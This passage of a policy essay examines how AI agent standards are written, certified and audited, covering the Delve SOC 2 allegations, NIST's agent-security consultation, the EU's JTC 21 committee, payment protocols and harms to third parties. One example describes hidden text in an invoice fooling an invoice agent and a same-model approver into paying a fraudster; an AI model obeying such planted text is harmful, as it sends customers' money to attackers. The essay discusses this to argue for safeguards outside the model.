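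In the PIP case, a company deceived its certifier. In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, a US start-up whose software helps companies pass SOC 2 and other audits, of helping to deceive its customers' customers. The group, writing as DeepDelver, alleges in *Delve* that the company supplied fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes, and in effect wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. It also alleges that the supposedly American auditors were Indian "certification mills" operating through empty US companies. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group worked from a leaked spreadsheet and alleges that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

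Similar wording isn't proof of fraud, since SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard text and companies that use the same software may well have similar controls. Evidence of meetings that never took place would be much harder to explain. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said in a statement on 4 April that ongoing cybersecurity and forensic investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Delve's chief executive called the source of the leak a hacker, not a whistleblower. Delve has since parted ways with its backer Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and WeMoral adds that a class action followed, but the claims against Delve are still allegations.

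Whatever the truth about Delve, its case resembles the old system in Gujarat in two ways. First, the offer looks too good for the work involved. WeMoral reports that Delve promised in days what normally takes six to twelve months, and Gujarat's auditors charged less than the cost of taking the readings. Second, the pattern appears only when someone compares many reports. A single reading just below the limit looks fine, and so does a single clean SOC 2 report. SOC 2 reports are usually private, so it took a leak for anyone to compare hundreds of them. A regulator that required vendors to file their reports centrally could run such comparisons routinely.

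### Which conditions agent regimes meet

Compliance seems most likely to reduce harm when the firm can't choose or reward its assessor, someone rechecks the assessor's work, the assessment measures the harm itself, and a bad result is expensive for the firm. The Gujarat reform met all four conditions. The ISO 14001 study suggests that the firm also has to put real effort into its own system, which is hard for an outsider to require.

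The regimes that now apply to agents meet some of these conditions:

| Regime | Who chooses the assessor? | Who rechecks the work? | Does it measure the agent's behaviour? | What can a bad result cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | The vendor, which also pays | FedRAMP's small staff | Hardly; it mostly covers security settings | Federal sales, unless agencies already depend on the product |
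| OCC bank examination | The OCC | Examiners can inspect the bank's records themselves | It can, if examiners look at payment logs | A formal finding, if the possible loss is material |
| FDA device review | FDA does the review | FDA can request the data and inspect the company | Yes, mainly through the company's own tests | Permission to sell the device |
| EU AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems | The provider assesses itself | An authority, perhaps after something goes wrong | This depends on unfinished standards | Penalties, but only after the rules apply in December 2027 |
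| AIUC-1 | The vendor | AIUC accredits the auditors and runs its own tests | Yes, in simulated attacks | The certificate, and perhaps insurance |

FDA review comes closest, but it covers only agents that count as medical devices. AIUC-1 is stronger on measurement than on independence. This weakness is normal, since the audited firm hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. FedRAMP has already had trouble with this arrangement, as its private conversations with Microsoft's assessors showed.

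Random rechecks would probably be the easiest of the four Gujarat changes to copy. FedRAMP or AIUC could have an independent laboratory repeat the assessor's tests on a random 20% of certified agents. If an assessor falsified reports on ten agents, the laboratory would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of retesting at least one of them. Rechecking an agent should be cheaper than visiting a factory, because the laboratory can rerun the same test invoices without travelling.

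An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so one mismatch between an assessor's result and the laboratory's recheck proves little. Pollution also varies from day to day, so the Gujarat researchers scored auditors on their average difference from the rechecks instead of on single readings. The vendor may also have changed the model since the assessment. It would have to keep a copy of the tested version so that the laboratory could tell whether a mismatch came from a dishonest assessor or a changed agent.

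Accurate reports would still need penalties behind them. The plants in Gujarat cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act. US bank examiners are now instructed to focus on material financial risks. If banks respond as the plants did, they will fix the agents that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars but not those that regularly lose a few thousand.

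## Who sets the requirements

Even an independent, well-paid assessor can only check what the text requires. If the text lets an invoice agent release its own payments, an honest assessor will pass the agent. The agent's safety therefore also depends on who writes the text, who chooses to apply it and who interprets it. Different people usually hold these three powers.

### One requirement from draft to audit

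Suppose the first draft of NIST's overlay for single agents bars an agent from releasing a payment it has prepared. NIST would probably work on the draft much as it did on its taxonomy of attacks, for which it reviewed the literature, talked to experts and did its own research before asking for public comments.

A vendor comments that the rule would hold up thousands of small payments. NIST's staff agree and change the text so that an agent needs a second party's approval only for payments above a certain amount. They leave the amount blank, as they do with many values in SP 800-53, and whoever applies the text has to fill it in.

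| Who decides | Power | What the requirement becomes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's staff | Writing | A second party must approve payments above a set amount |
| A regulator | Choosing | The amount is $10,000 |
| The vendor | Interpreting | The second party can be another agent running on the same model |
| The assessor | Interpreting | The vendor's arrangement is acceptable |
| A large bank | Choosing, by contract | A person must approve every payment the bank makes |

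A furniture maker that buys the standard product gets an agent that releases payments of up to $10,000 on its own, while a copy of the same model approves larger ones. If hidden text in an invoice fools the first agent, it may well fool the second, and the company could send a fraudster $50,000. Nobody decided to allow this, and each change that led to it looked reasonable at the time. The bank avoids the problem because it is big enough to demand its own terms.

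If a standards committee writes the text instead of NIST, its members negotiate until no serious objection remains, and national standards bodies often vote on the result.

Vague wording in a standard shifts power from the people who write it to the people who interpret it. If NIST had written "a person" instead of "a second party", neither the vendor nor the assessor could have accepted another agent as the second party. Firms that ask for flexible standards are therefore also asking for more power to interpret them.

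### Who answered NIST's request

In January 2026, NIST asked industry, academia and the security community for comments on agent security (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). It received more than 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank.

They name 71 filers. About 40 are companies, among them Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and JPMorgan Chase, and at least 11 are trade associations. Five are university groups, and one, the California Privacy Protection Agency, is a US public authority. The list has no trade union, patients' group or consumer group. (The Consumer Technology Association, which is on it, represents electronics companies.)

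The list is incomplete. It omits the Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* and the comments of two industry coalitions that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes. The docket numbers run past 500, which suggests that NIST received many other comments. A union may have written one of them, but ordinary users and workers were clearly not prominent among the commenters.

The most common request in the comments to NIST was to extend existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. NIST had announced its overlays months earlier, so the comments can't have given it that idea. They may have had more influence on how agencies define incidents. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Seven months later, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the "SI control incident", which fills much of that gap. The companies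 may have persuaded the agencies, or the agencies may have noticed the problem themselves.

Some commenters' proposals closely match the products they sell. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming service based on domain names. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to be "first-class digital identities". Both ideas may be good, but Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST picks could become the default, leaving rivals to rebuild their products around it.

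Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, which today's agents don't reach. For an invoice agent that makes 2,000 payments a day, that range runs from two wrong payments a day to one every 50 days. In Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary, no vendor proposes a failure rate of its own.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, NIST's overview by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Lost sales give vendors a reason to want good standards, but less reason to care about harm that their customers never notice.

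### Who sits on the European committee

The standards for the EU's AI Act come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The committee doesn't publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched for them on LinkedIn. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, or 55% together. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

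The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. A year later, however, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

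Both counts could be roughly right. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts in January 2025. If there were exactly 200, industry's share would be between 39%, if none of the 57 experts the campaigners missed worked for industry, and 68%, if all of them did. Some "independents" in the questionnaire may be consultants, whom the campaigners counted with industry. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

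Head counts are a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep up with the work and at most five write the standards. National standards bodies vote on drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager.

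These sources are anonymous, and the organisation quoting them has a clear position. But the few public membership lists are consistent with its account. Two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one came from industry.

Other groups hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. In its reply to the Ombudsman, CEN-CENELEC pointed to the committee's website and to a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter helps outsiders follow the work but doesn't show who argued for what.

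The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The call for more openness two days later was therefore a suggestion for improvement.

### Banks, payment firms and protocols

The compliance software company Tandem (2026) explains that Treasury's AI framework for finance came from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between the existing Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council and Finance and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee. The council represents financial firms and their trade associations, and the committee brings together regulators.

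The arrangement probably made the framework more practical, but authorities that may later adopt it helped write it and may be slow to see its faults. Bank customers have no organization of their own in the partnership, so they have to rely on the regulators to represent them.

Banks have less control over the rules for shopping agents. In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for agentic commerce, in which agents buy things for people. But *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that fintechs and payment companies were already moving ahead. Google had announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, and OpenAI and the payment company Stripe had released their Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month.

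The design of a payment protocol can determine whether a bank is able to check that an agent followed its customer's instructions. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for under $100, and it buys $95 sandals. Google's protocol uses signed records called mandates to show what the customer authorised, so the bank could compare the purchase with the instruction. If a protocol passed on only the amount and the card details, the bank couldn't make that comparison, even if its principles required customers to stay in control. Banks can still refuse payments that arrive without the evidence they want, but refusing gets harder once many shops use the protocol.

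Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, the main protocol for connecting agents to tools, and in December 2025 gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payment company Block founded the new body with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Its board controls the budget and approves new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

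Anyone can read the protocol for free and propose changes, so it is far more open than JTC 21. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, belongs to industry working groups there. But open participation still favours organisations that can pay engineers to take part every week.

### The argument that industry will capture the rules

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. For agent standards, the argument runs as follows:

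1. Writing a standard takes money, time and technical knowledge.
2. Companies that build and sell agents have the most of all three.
3. The details of a standard affect who pays for safeguards and who bears the losses.
4. People who do most of the drafting can shape those details in their own favour.
5. Authorities adopt the result without changing it much.

Therefore, the requirements for agents will tend to favour the companies that sell them.

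The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the table of changes to the payment rule illustrates the third. The classic study supporting the fourth is *The New Global Rulers* (2011) by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. They surveyed companies in Europe and the United States about international product standards, including those of ISO and IEC, and concluded that such standards create winners and losers even when everyone describes them as technical. Firms had more influence if they learned of proposals early and their country presented a unified position.

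European firms did better than American ones on both counts because Europe's national standards bodies fitted well into the international system, while the American system was fragmented. This complicates the capture argument, since size and technical strength alone didn't give firms control. If Corporate Europe Observatory is right, however, large US companies have since got around their disadvantage by joining several European national bodies.

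The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 tests the last two premises. According to an expert who took part, large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use this management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at the international level. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because it focuses on risks to the organisation, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

So an authority can reject a text that industry prefers. But the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and the EU later postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards weren't ready. Some participants suspected companies of deliberately causing delays. There is no proof of that, but a company that prefers no rule to a strict one benefits from the delay even if it eventually loses the dispute.

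### Expertise, balance and competition

Companies do know things that standards writers need. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others told NIST that defences inside a model are insufficient and that agents need at least one enforced limit outside it. Two research groups cited attacks that got past internal defences more than 90% of the time. Nannini and colleagues also concluded, from EU law, that agents need limits outside the model. On this point, the companies gave good advice, and they asked for more than assurances about the model's behaviour.

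Expertise is less useful for deciding how much harm is acceptable. An engineer can estimate that an agent will misdirect one payment in 5,000, but the estimate doesn't settle whether the people waiting for those payments should have to accept that error rate.

Another reply is that consensus procedures require balance, as OMB's Circular A-119 does for the bodies it prefers. But a balance requirement doesn't give every member the same time to read 300 comments before a meeting, and it doesn't cover NIST's own texts. NIST's staff can therefore side with one Princeton comment against forty from vendors, which could protect those texts from capture but also makes the outcome depend on the staff's judgement and on what their political superiors want.

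Wallsten and Oh Lam think competition makes capture difficult for now. Agents depend on models, cloud services, identity software and monitoring tools from many companies, so no single company's preferences would define the framework. This is a good reason to doubt that one vendor could rig the rules against its rivals, though the App Association warned that standards could lock out small developers if they are written for companies with the resources of a large cloud provider.

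It works less well for interests that vendors share. Trade associations generally asked NIST for voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them much safer. It may be right about some rules. But Okta and GoDaddy can disagree completely about how to identify an agent and still both prefer a standard that lets them decide how many mistakes the agent may make.

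### Can the public read the standards?

Standards bodies often fund their work by selling copies of their standards, so people may have to pay to read a rule that affects them. Courts in the United States and Europe have limited this practice.

In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), three standards bodies sued a non-profit that had put their standards online. The D.C. Circuit held that fair use, an exception to copyright, covers posting standards for non-commercial use once they have been incorporated by reference into law. The court didn't decide whether such standards lose their copyright altogether.

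The same non-profit won a case in Europe the next year. In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission had to release four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because they were part of EU law and the public had an overriding interest in reading them.

Both decisions depend on a standard's legal force, so they don't cover many of the texts that matter for agents. The FDA has incorporated ISO 13485 into its rules, and anyone can read it online for free. But a patient generally has to buy a copy of ISO 14971, which the FDA only recognises, and a supplier generally has to buy ISO/IEC 42001 to learn what a customer's certificate means. NIST's texts are free whatever their legal status, which is an advantage of having a government institute write them.

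The European decision also applies late in the process. The Commission argues that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no similar right to drafts or minutes. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry, but by then the committee has settled most of the text. They can't see which arguments the committee rejected or who made them.

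### Limits on delegating power to private bodies

The US Constitution limits how far the government can let private groups make binding rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. It called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them.

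The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It allowed a private company to help the Federal Communications Commission run a fund for telephone and internet access because the Commission still made the final decisions.

A regulator can usually make a private standard binding by reviewing and adopting a particular edition. A rule that automatically adopted every future edition would be harder to defend, because the committee that writes the standard could then change the law without any official's agreement.

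The doctrine offers little protection when a standard gains its force in other ways. A bank whose examiners keep asking about a private standard can't easily claim that the government has delegated power to the body that wrote it, because the bank is formally free to ignore the standard. The same is true of a vendor that needs a private certificate to get insurance.

In Europe, the objection is more political than constitutional. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic". The Commission replies that it keeps control at the end of the process, when it can refuse to cite a standard. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard that the Commission has cited. During drafting, however, the Commission's seven registered representatives can only observe and advise, not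 vote, and the Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

The division of work between the Commission and the standards committee works well if the committee's decisions are purely technical. The Commission can tell whether a standard on human oversight covers everything in the Act. It is less clear whether the Commission could object if the committee allowed an approval screen to show forty payments at once, although that choice might determine whether a reviewer notices one that should be rejected.

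### People who neither buy nor sell agents

A small supplier that the furniture maker owes $8,000 can lose that money because of an invoice agent the supplier didn't choose. The agent might overwrite the supplier's bank details, or wrongly flag the supplier as fraudulent and hold back its payment for two months. The supplier has no contract with the agent's vendor and probably doesn't know the agent exists.

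Buyers protect third parties only up to a point. Suppose an extra check on suppliers' bank details costs a furniture maker $3,000 a year. It saves the furniture maker $2,000 in losses and its suppliers $4,000 in late payments and wasted time. The check is worth having because it saves $6,000 in total, but the furniture maker loses $1,000 by paying for it. If only vendors and buyers help write the standard, neither has a financial reason to ask for the check.

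Patients are in a similar position when a hospital buys a dosing agent, though the FDA has a legal duty to consider their safety. Bank regulators mainly protect banks and depositors, so they are less concerned with a bank's unpaid supplier. The supplier can sue, but a lawsuit over $8,000 is rarely worth the cost, and the vendor may be able to use its compliance with a standard as evidence that it was careful.

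In their October incident practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties. But the practices are voluntary, so the organisation whose agent caused the harm decides whether to contact the people harmed. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

NIST says its incident workshop in May drew more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. Even at an event that size, a small supplier that doesn't know it has a stake is represented only if someone attends on its behalf.

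### Funded seats and other reforms

The EU already pays some groups to take part in setting standards. On average, it gives about €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation. These sums cover standards for all kinds of products, including toys, machines, lifts and AI. If one expert costs €90,000 a year, the confederation can afford about four people for all of this work.

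The funding has helped all four groups follow JTC 21, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But the groups have no vote on the final text and no automatic place in the international committees where many European drafts originate. The Commission's evaluation found that long procedures, costs and a lack of specialist skills still hold the groups back. Funded seats seem worth keeping, but they would be more effective if they came with a vote or a right to a written answer when the committee rejects an objection.

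The United States could pay for contributions instead of seats. California already does this in utility regulation, where consumer groups can recover their costs if they make a substantial contribution to a decision. NIST could offer similar payments to groups that represent small suppliers or patients. However, a group would have to spend the money first and might not get it back.

Disclosure would be less burdensome. Corporate Europe Observatory wants committees to publish members' affiliations and consultants to name their clients. The Commission objects that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a fair objection to copying those rules in full, but consultants could name their clients and still take part. The Commission is also concerned about how openness would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, but this applies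 more to publishing drafts than to publishing affiliations.

Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, would have the Commission write the requirements on politically contested subjects. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their proposal to use "common specifications", which the AI Act already allows. An elected parliament can hold the Commission to account in ways it can't hold CEN. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no current plans for such specifications. It also had only about a dozen officials to review all the draft AI standards in 2025, and companies would shift their lobbying to the Commission.

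Public authorities could get some of the same benefit by setting the error limit themselves and having a technical committee define how to test an agent and count its errors. The FDA can already do this by recognising a test method without its pass mark, and a regulator does something similar when it fills in a blank in SP 800-53. For the invoice agent, engineers would define what counts as a misdirected payment, and the regulator would consult publicly on how many are acceptable. An association of small suppliers could explain in that consultation how a missing $8,000 payment affects its members, even if it couldn't follow two years of drafting meetings.
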